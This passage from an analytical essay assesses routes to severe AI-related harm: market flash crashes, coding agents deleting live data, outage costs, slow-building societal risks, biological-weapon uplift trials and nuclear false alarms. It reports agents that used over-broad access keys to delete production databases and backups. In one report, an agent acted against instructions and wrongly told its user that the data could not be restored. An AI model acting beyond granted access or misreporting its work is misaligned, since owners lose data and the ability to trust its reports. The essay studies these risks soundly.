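Automated systems can also cause a crash together when none of them has a fault. The best-documented case is the stock market's flash crash of May 6, 2010. American regulators traced it to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed an index of 500 large companies. Its selling program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. The crash then fed on itself:

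1. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon tried to get rid of them.
2. They sold them largely to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
3. All this trading raised the total volume, so the investment company's program sold faster.
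4. Other buyers withdrew, and the fall spread from futures to individual shares, a few of which sold for a cent.

The market recovered most of its loss within half an hour of the fall, after the five-second pause in futures trading. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A brief fall in share prices destroys very little, so the loss of almost $1 trillion for those minutes did far less harm than $100 billion of damage would. A fall does harm if it lasts long enough to bankrupt firms or make people spend less. Economists commonly estimate that American households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of share value they lose. On that basis, a loss of $1 trillion would have to last more than three years to reduce spending by $100 billion. Prices that fall because of a malfunction tend to recover sooner, since the companies are worth as much as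 before. The danger is greater if the malfunction hits banks that are already weak.

Financial authorities worry that AI will make such episodes more likely. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's main economies, warned that financial firms could come to depend on a few AI suppliers. It added that widespread use of similar models and data could make firms trade in the same direction. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that an AI trading system might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to cause that stress without anyone having asked it to.

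Neither authority had observed a crash caused by AI agents when it gave its warning. But such a crash does not require a better model. Fairly simple programs were enough for the 2010 crash, and agents using the same model to process the same news could all sell within seconds of one another.

### Agents that deleted the wrong data

AI agents have done much less damage in ordinary business use than CrowdStrike's update did, but some of that damage has been harder to undo. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to the company's cloud provider. Some rental firms then had no record of customers arriving to collect their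 cars.

The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it tried to fix the problem itself, using an access key that was meant for a limited purpose but allowed almost anything. The cloud provider deleted the data without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same place as the original. PocketOS's latest separate copy was months old, and the company could not fully recover the data added since.

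IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Most of the story comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, though other developers pointed out that user error might have contributed. Even by Crane's account, the agent's mistake was only one of several failures. A confirmation step or a backup stored elsewhere would have made the mistake a minor nuisance.

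Three months later, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake. It mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a television season. In 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database against its user's instructions and wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

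Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it gains if companies take such cases seriously. The count is also weak evidence of how often agents fail unless one knows how many tasks they completed safely. Still, the cases establish that present systems can destroy data that its owners need, using access that people gave the systems for routine work.

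### From $5 billion to $100 billion

Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost $5.4 billion. A severe outcome would cost about 18.5 times as much. That ratio overstates the gap, because the estimate covers only some of the victims. If the worldwide loss was $10 billion, an outage would have to be ten times as costly to be severe.

The size of such a loss depends on how many organisations the fault hits, how much each loses per day, and how many days it lasts. The 2024 figures indicate roughly how far each would have to change. The average loss was $44 million per company, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). Dividing the $5.4 billion total by that average suggests the outage hit about 123 of the 500 companies. Manufacturers lost an average of $6 million and airlines $143 million.

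| Outage | Estimated loss to the Fortune 500 |
|---|---|
| As in 2024 | $5.4 billion |
| All the companies hit, at the same average loss | $22 billion |
| All hit, each losing as much as the average airline did | $71 billion |
| The same, but lasting half as long again | $107 billion |

The last two rows assume that every company would suffer as badly as an airline, which is unlikely if only their office computers fail. It becomes more plausible as companies let agents run their ordering, scheduling and customer service, because an outage would then stop the main business. The table also assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the length of the outage. It may grow faster, because a shop, for example, can take orders on paper for a day but not for a month.

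Recovery was quick in 2024 because the faulty update left the data on the machines intact. An agent that deletes data does lasting harm, as happened at PocketOS. A severe outcome would require about 330 losses the size of Maersk's in the NotPetya attack. Many large companies already let agents change live systems, and a flaw that made those agents delete both data and backups at several hundred such companies on the same day would probably be enough.

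Power is the most dangerous service to lose because almost every other service depends on it. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texas homes without electricity, some for several days. The state counted 246 deaths, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion in economic losses. Frozen equipment caused most of the failures, and the estimates include other storm damage. Still, a power failure of a few days in one state helped bring the total loss to about the level of a severe outcome.

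In August 2003, a software bug contributed to a blackout that cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The bug disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators did not notice that power lines were failing. Researchers estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where power was out for about a day. At that rate, roughly 11 deaths per million people per day, a three-day blackout affecting 100 million people would kill more than 3,000. The rate would probably rise after the first day, as hospital generators ran out of fuel.

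Losing payment or hospital systems alone would probably not be enough to cause severe harm unless the outage was very long. In February 2024, attackers disabled Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Some services stayed down for weeks, and its owner estimated its own costs for the year at about $3 billion. Other companies also lost money, and some patients struggled to get their medicines, but total losses were well below $100 billion.

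Sudden severe harm therefore seems possible in principle with no gain in capability, but the necessary exposure is missing. Agents would have to gain control over systems that cannot easily work without them and whose failures last for days, and a single fault would have to reach many of those systems at once. Power companies and hospitals have good reasons to adopt agents slowly, but no single customer can control this risk, which is one of those Dafoe calls structural.

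### Harm that builds up slowly

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation. A *decisive* catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event that a healthier society would have survived. Climate change builds up in a similar way, since no single emission does much damage.

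Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the example also supports the objection.

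Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, splits a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these harms will together be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the total will be large enough for a catastrophe. The second claim does most of the work. Bales supports it with four ways in which one harm could leave society less able to deal with the others:

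- Unemployment and inequality could turn people against those in charge and weaken the state.
- Each harm would use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and guarded homes, so the people with the most power would have less reason to act.
- Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what the problem is.

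From there, Bales describes three routes to catastrophe: a few people gain extreme power, AI systems end up making most important decisions, or an AI takes over a society too weak to resist. Bales wants to show only that the model deserves study, and sets aside cases in which AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Bales also admits that some harms could reduce others, for instance if a dramatic accident led to careful regulation.

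The third account puts less weight on crises. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need their labour, spending and taxes. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and the companies that profited could use their money to shape laws and public opinion in their favour. People might still be rich for a while, but they would have less and less say over what the economy produced, until they could no longer be sure of getting food or energy.

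All three accounts require more capable AI than the systems of late 2026. Kulveit and colleagues' account requires the largest advance, because AI has to become a better choice than people in almost every role, even if it gets there in small steps. Bales rules out some extreme possibilities, such as change too fast for people to follow or an AI with limitless ambitions, but assumes that AI will quickly match or surpass people at many tasks. Kasirzadeh's account does not require a superintelligence, but its 2040 scenario includes AI that maintains itself and helps people with little expertise make deadlier germs. All three accounts also concern extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which would be much worse than a severe outcome.

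A weaker version of the argument might need no gain in capability at all. Bales mentions in passing that a society less able to respond would also be more vulnerable to other disasters, such as pandemics. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. If disinformation from present models made a similar pandemic 1% deadlier, more than 10,000 additional people would die. That is a small increase, but it would be very hard to tell whether AI had caused it.

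### Mediocre systems and misplaced trust

One fictional scenario from 2025 requires less capable AI than any of these accounts. A company called Vastum buys a firm and replaces almost all of its architects with a chatbot, which designs an apartment building without a boiler room. The developer still makes money because the design is so cheap, and only the residents suffer. Other industries follow, while companies and politicians who profit from AI dismiss the experts who complain. Eventually, a badly designed warning system that has passed more than a million hours of simulated tests mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

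The writer calls the scenario very unlikely. AI would have to be better than it was in 2025, and people would have to trust it far more. The public would probably demand regulation long before the end, so the scenario also needs a small group of very rich people who can ignore voters. In its favour, the scenario requires much less capability than the usual AI takeover stories, and it works even if the AI means well. It could also stay relevant as AI improves, if people's trust grows faster than the systems' abilities.

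In the same story, companies and officials dismiss 90% of air traffic controllers and blame the resulting plane crashes on something else. Real aviation authorities have reacted faster. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people. Every 737 MAX had the same software, but regulators around the world grounded them within days of the second crash, and the death toll stayed well below the thousands. Misplaced trust in a mediocre system is most dangerous where the harm is harder to see than a plane crash, or where the first failure is already disastrous.

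The computer scientist Boaz Barak, of Harvard and OpenAI, also thinks that a disaster need not have one dramatic cause. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he groups the bad outcomes into deliberate misuse, loss of control over AI, a few people seizing power, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many things go wrong together. (This is unrelated to the incoherent errors in the paper of that name.) Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be a hot mess. He compares this to the First World War, which no government intended to become a four-year global conflict.

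Barak expects things to go well overall, and his guess applies only if they do not. It also concerns a period of rapid progress, so it gives little direct evidence about systems whose capabilities do not improve. But some of the factors he lists are already familiar, including minor safety incidents that frighten people and sudden swings between promoting AI and restricting it.

### What share of the harm belongs to AI?

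If a disaster has many causes, one can ask how much smaller it would have been without AI. This is easy to answer when the effects of the causes add up, but harder when the causes interact, as they do in Bales's model. Suppose misinformation written by AI would cause $10 billion of damage by itself, a failing health service would also cause $10 billion by itself, and together they cause $100 billion. Removing either one would avoid $90 billion of damage. In one sense, AI is responsible for 90% of the damage, but so is the failing health service, and the two shares add up to 180%.

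A common way to make the shares add up is to average what a cause adds when it comes first and when it comes last. AI adds $10 billion if it comes first and $90 billion if it comes last, so its share is $50 billion. This is a fair way to divide blame, but a government choosing a remedy needs to know how much harm each one would prevent and what it would cost. If repairing the health service is cheaper than controlling the misinformation, it may be the better precaution against an AI disaster.

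Chin classifies the gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent and no defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it has to happen after AI has entered society. This makes the smallest harmful increase in capability hard to identify. Present AI can be said to have contributed a little to almost any large disaster, so if any contribution counted, the answer would almost always be zero. A stricter test is whether the disaster would have stayed below the threshold without AI. The example passes this test because the health service alone would have cost only $10 billion. A pandemic that would have killed a million people without AI would fail it, even if AI made the pandemic 1% worse.

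### Would institutions correct course?

Slow harm leaves time to respond, so anyone who predicts a gradual catastrophe has to explain why people would not use that time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not, and that the usual remedies would weaken as the problem grew. Voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but a state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen.

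Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that they describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them. This objection is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and both papers argue that society's power to correct itself would shrink, rather than ignoring that power. But neither paper tests whether it would shrink fast enough.

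Whether the harm grows depends on how much of it institutions undo. Suppose the harm from AI would grow by 20% a year if nobody intervened, and institutions undo a fixed share of it each year. If they undo 10%, the harm still grows by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) and doubles in about nine years. If they undo 20%, it shrinks by 4% a year. Jedlička expects people to push back harder as the harm becomes obvious, while Bales, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the harm to weaken people's ability to push back. Nobody has measured either effect for AI.

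Experience suggests that institutions respond well to sudden, visible failures. A few weeks after the flash crash, American exchanges began to halt trading in individual shares whose price moved too fast. Such fixes can cause new problems. On August 24, 2015, there were more than 1,200 halts, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change, and warns that AI, like climate change, may be gradual, diffuse and politically disputed. If so, a pause in development would not automatically give society useful time to adapt.

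People could also overreact. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, perhaps before any such AI exists. The paper's example of a self-fulfilling belief is a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. If a false report that AI agents had emptied customers' accounts started a run on several large banks, the damage could be severe even though no AI had touched the money.

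## How much would a small gain add to the danger of a man-made pandemic?

Writers on AI risk often name biology as the area where a given level of AI capability could do the most harm, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, a few cases can become millions without further work by whoever caused them, so an AI system would only have to help someone cause the first few. Recovery is also slower than from a cyberattack, for which a patch may already exist, as it did for WannaCry. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about a year after the outbreak began.

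A man-made pandemic could begin when an attacker releases a pathogen, which fits the war framing, or when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory by accident, which fits the meltdown framing. An attacker needs skill, which an AI might supply. An accident can become more likely simply because more people are doing dangerous work.

### Releases that nobody intended

On April 2, 1979, a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 68 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter without logging the removal, and that the next shift had started the machinery without a filter. If Alibek's second-hand account is right, the accident resembled Chernobyl, where a shift also took over a plant with some of its protections switched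 off. Anthrax very rarely passes from person to person, so k was close to zero and the outbreak did not spread beyond the people exposed to the spores.

In 1977, an influenza virus spread around the world even though its subtype had stopped circulating in humans in 1957. The virus was almost identical to samples from about 1950, which suggests that someone had kept it in storage. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak to an accidental release during laboratory work. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial most likely, and notes that the exact place is difficult to determine. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. A commonly repeated figure is 700,000, and even 7,000 deaths would be a severe outcome.

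According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had already warned of the danger, urging extreme caution with live vaccines of a related kind because the virus might spread. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received an old pandemic strain by mistake in kits for checking their work, and health authorities told them to destroy it.

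An AI could make such accidents more frequent while helping only well-meaning people. Suppose it doubles the number of groups doing hazardous research, and the newcomers have three times as many accidents per group as the established laboratories. Total accidents would then quadruple. AI could also reduce the accident rate by checking safety plans, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

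### Intent and ability

Deliberate attacks with pathogens are very rare. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks that anyone studying terrorism should first ask why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do seldom have the biological expertise and resources. The uplift argument is that AI could bring intent and ability together more often:

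successful attacks per year = people who intend one × share who try × share who can finish

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The chance of a successful attack is then about 0.1% a year. If AI makes each person seven times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to about 0.7%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the result is proportional to each of them, so it is useful to estimate how much AI multiplies a person's chance of success even without knowing the rest. AI could also lead more people to try, since people are more likely to start a project they expect to complete.

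*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives rough estimates for a scenario in which AI help might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, and implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The annual figures are averages across many years with no such epidemic and rare years with a disaster far above the threshold. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain.

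The argument does not show how large the uplift is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

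Tests of knowledge seem to support Brent and McKelvey. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a well-known virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and recent models working alone 55% to 61%. The novices may have used weaker models, but they probably also failed to make full use of them.

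Laboratory work adds further ways to fail. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus but yield a harmless product. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

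The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI helped or hindered.

Some of the smaller results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. They had not originally planned the pooled analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

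The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can rule out a very large effect on each task, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect that matters over a whole pathway.

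### From one task to a whole pathway

Suppose a pathway has five independent tasks and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. The chance of completing all five then rises by a factor of 1.4^5, or about 5.4. Replacing 1.4 with the two ends of the interval gives factors of about 0.2 and 123.

| Uplift per task | Uplift over five tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 2.62 | 123 |

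The figures 0.2 and 123 are simple fifth powers, and they do not form a 95% interval for the whole pathway. The true answer could be near either end only if the effect were extreme in the same direction on all five tasks. A 2.62-fold increase is also impossible for some tasks. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so no help could have made success there 2.62 times as likely.

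Even 5.4 is probably too high. Multiplying 1.4 over the three core tasks would give 2.7, but Hong and colleagues estimated the uplift for completing all three at about 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that success at different tasks is correlated, because people who are good with their hands tend to do well at several tasks, with or without AI.

The table still shows why a result of "no significant difference" is only mildly reassuring. The data are compatible both with AI being useless to a would-be attacker and with AI making the attacker several times as likely to succeed. A modest further gain on each task could also compound. If uplift per task rose from 1.4 to 1.6, the five-task figure would nearly double, from 5.4 to 10.5.

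### Better advice since 2025

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's records for one of the core tasks, including the participants' conversations with the models. In this task, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 then succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

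But many people had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is an upper estimate, because the people who spotted the right answer may also have been better in the laboratory.

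Choosing materials and a method requires no manual skill, so a better model could remove this obstacle by itself. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The late-2026 baseline therefore already includes some of the small gain that this pathway seemed to lack in mid-2025.

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model, so the effect of that gain is unknown. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3 to write a plan. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are still at an early stage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that large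 samples are possible. The organisers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new randomised trial every six months. It also warns that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their participants had an easier task than an attacker would. But the participants worked alone for a fixed eight weeks and could not study at home, while an attacker could take a year and find accomplices.

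### The levels that developers say they have reached

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI's newest models have this rating. The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

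Anthropic uses a similar pair of thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

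Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Such a rating means that the company lacks good evidence of safety. It does not require that any novice has succeeded, so it is compatible with the result of the Hong trial. Knowledge tests also influenced the companies' decisions, but it is doubtful whether these tests predict success in the laboratory.

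The upper threshold, CB-2, concerns a different group of people, and Anthropic redefined it in version 3.3 of its policy. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams that include experts, while the new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could meet the old description without meeting the new one. The margin below CB-2 has become narrow. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

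Help for trained people may increase the danger more than help for novices. Suppose ten trained people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing, in addition to the 1,000 novices who each have a one-in-a-million chance. Making the novices five times as likely to succeed adds 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk, while making the trained people only twice as likely adds one percentage point.

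The first reports of suspicious use also involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked research that could support biological weapons development. All the users were working scientists, and the company could not say that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic also said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that this was no longer true of its newer ones (The Indian Express, *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*). Vaccine research can look much the same as weapons research,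 so these figures are better evidence of what the models can do than of how many people mean harm.

Safeguards limit what an attacker can get from a model, but they sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological filters had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because users can run them without the developer's filters. A small gain in the best open model may therefore add more danger than the same gain in a well-guarded commercial one.

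### What forecasters expect

Parry, Williams and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 77 people to predict the result of the Hong trial before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median prediction that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 8% and 16%.

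The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or attack, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the result of the trial. They then considered how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models. The last column below assumes the annual risk stays the same for five years.

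| AI-assisted novices who complete the core tasks | Median risk for one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

A fivefold rise in novices' success only about doubled the forecasters' estimate of the risk, so they evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles. They also expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of AI-assisted novices would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If these forecasts are right, a small gain in capability would barely change the danger. But most participants made the second forecast before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how much bad advice contributed to the low success rate.

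An earlier survey by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, points to a larger effect. The median estimate among 46 experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Recent models appear to have reached that level, based on scores in Hindustan Times.

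The two surveys produced very different estimates, about 1.5% a year for someone who relies on knowledge tests and 0.2% for someone who relies on the laboratory trial. Part of the gap arises because the surveys asked different people, and the second included many superforecasters. Both figures are opinions about an event with almost no precedents. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Both surveys asked about disasters much larger than the minimum for a severe outcome, so the chance of an outbreak that kills several thousand people must be higher.

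### Skill, materials and screening

The oldest objection to the uplift argument is that a lack of instructions was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that protocols have been published for decades, and that biologists learn their craft by working with a mentor and failing repeatedly. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. Participants in the Hong trial seem to have missed this kind of hands-on teaching, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as more helpful than any single model.

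Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The trial partly supports this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Nearly everyone failed the later core tasks, but Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of that failure to wrong advice. A lack of hands-on skill is probably a real obstacle, though a smaller one than the headline result suggests.

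The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials, which is a separate obstacle. A model that can explain every step of a procedure still cannot make a supplier fill a suspicious order. If AI made an attacker 5.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but screening stopped 80% of attempts that would otherwise have gone ahead, the overall risk would be only 8% higher than before. The experts in the institute's first survey thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA, together with safeguards on AI, could bring the risk almost back to its original level, according to the summary on Longterm Wiki.

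Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in November 2026. RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and preparation for an attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Screening works against a novice whether they use a very good model or a textbook, so governments can strengthen it without first knowing how much models help. It would do less to prevent a repeat of 1977, because a laboratory that already stores a pathogen does not need to order one.

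## Could AI tip states into a war?

The weapons for a nuclear war already exist, so AI would have to add very little to cause one, such as an error, some extra speed or a wrong belief. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 70,000 people almost at once. A single modern warhead exploding over a city would therefore do far more than enough harm to count as a severe outcome, and a conventional war between large states could also be severe.

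Such a war fits both the meltdown and war framings, because it may start with an accident but ends with two governments fighting each other on purpose. Political scientists speak of *inadvertent escalation* when a state does something that it considers limited or defensive, and its opponent treats it as the start of a larger attack. Unlike an AI's war on humanity, this kind of war doesn't require the AI to have a goal or plan of its own.

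### From false alarm to war

A war that begins with a false alarm would go through roughly five steps:

1. A sensor, computer or analyst wrongly reports an attack, or preparations for one.
2. Officers decide whether to believe the report and what to tell their leaders.
3. The government takes precautions, such as sending bombers into the air.
4. Its opponent detects the precautions, mistakes them for preparations to attack, and takes its own.
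5. Each side now has more reason to expect an attack and less time to check, until one of them decides that it is safer to shoot first.

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch because data from a training tape had entered the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes. By then, the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him, and fighters were also in the air.

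On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The missiles would have arrived in about half an hour, so he had only minutes to decide if Soviet leaders were to have time to respond. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected by high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so he does not deserve sole credit for preventing a war. But relations between the two countries were unusually bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that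 month, killing 269 people.

An automated adviser could change each step. At the first, it might catch errors, such as by detecting that an apparent attack matches a training exercise, but it could also make new ones, because there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on. At the second, its effect would depend heavily on its data. In 1979, an adviser connected to the radars might have found in seconds what took the officers six minutes. An adviser that had only the data on the officers' screens would probably have confirmed the attack, because the tape simulated one. In 1983, a language model might have made Petrov's argument about the five missiles, or it might have accepted the warning, which the satellite system had rated as highly reliable.

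At the third and fourth steps, the adviser would mainly speed things up. Commanders could use the time it saves to recheck the warning, but they could also use it to launch more aircraft before anyone has finished checking. If both sides' systems interpret and answer each other's moves within seconds, a crisis could move faster than the people in charge can respond, as trading did in the flash crash. By the fifth step, leaders may have only their advisers' summaries to go on.

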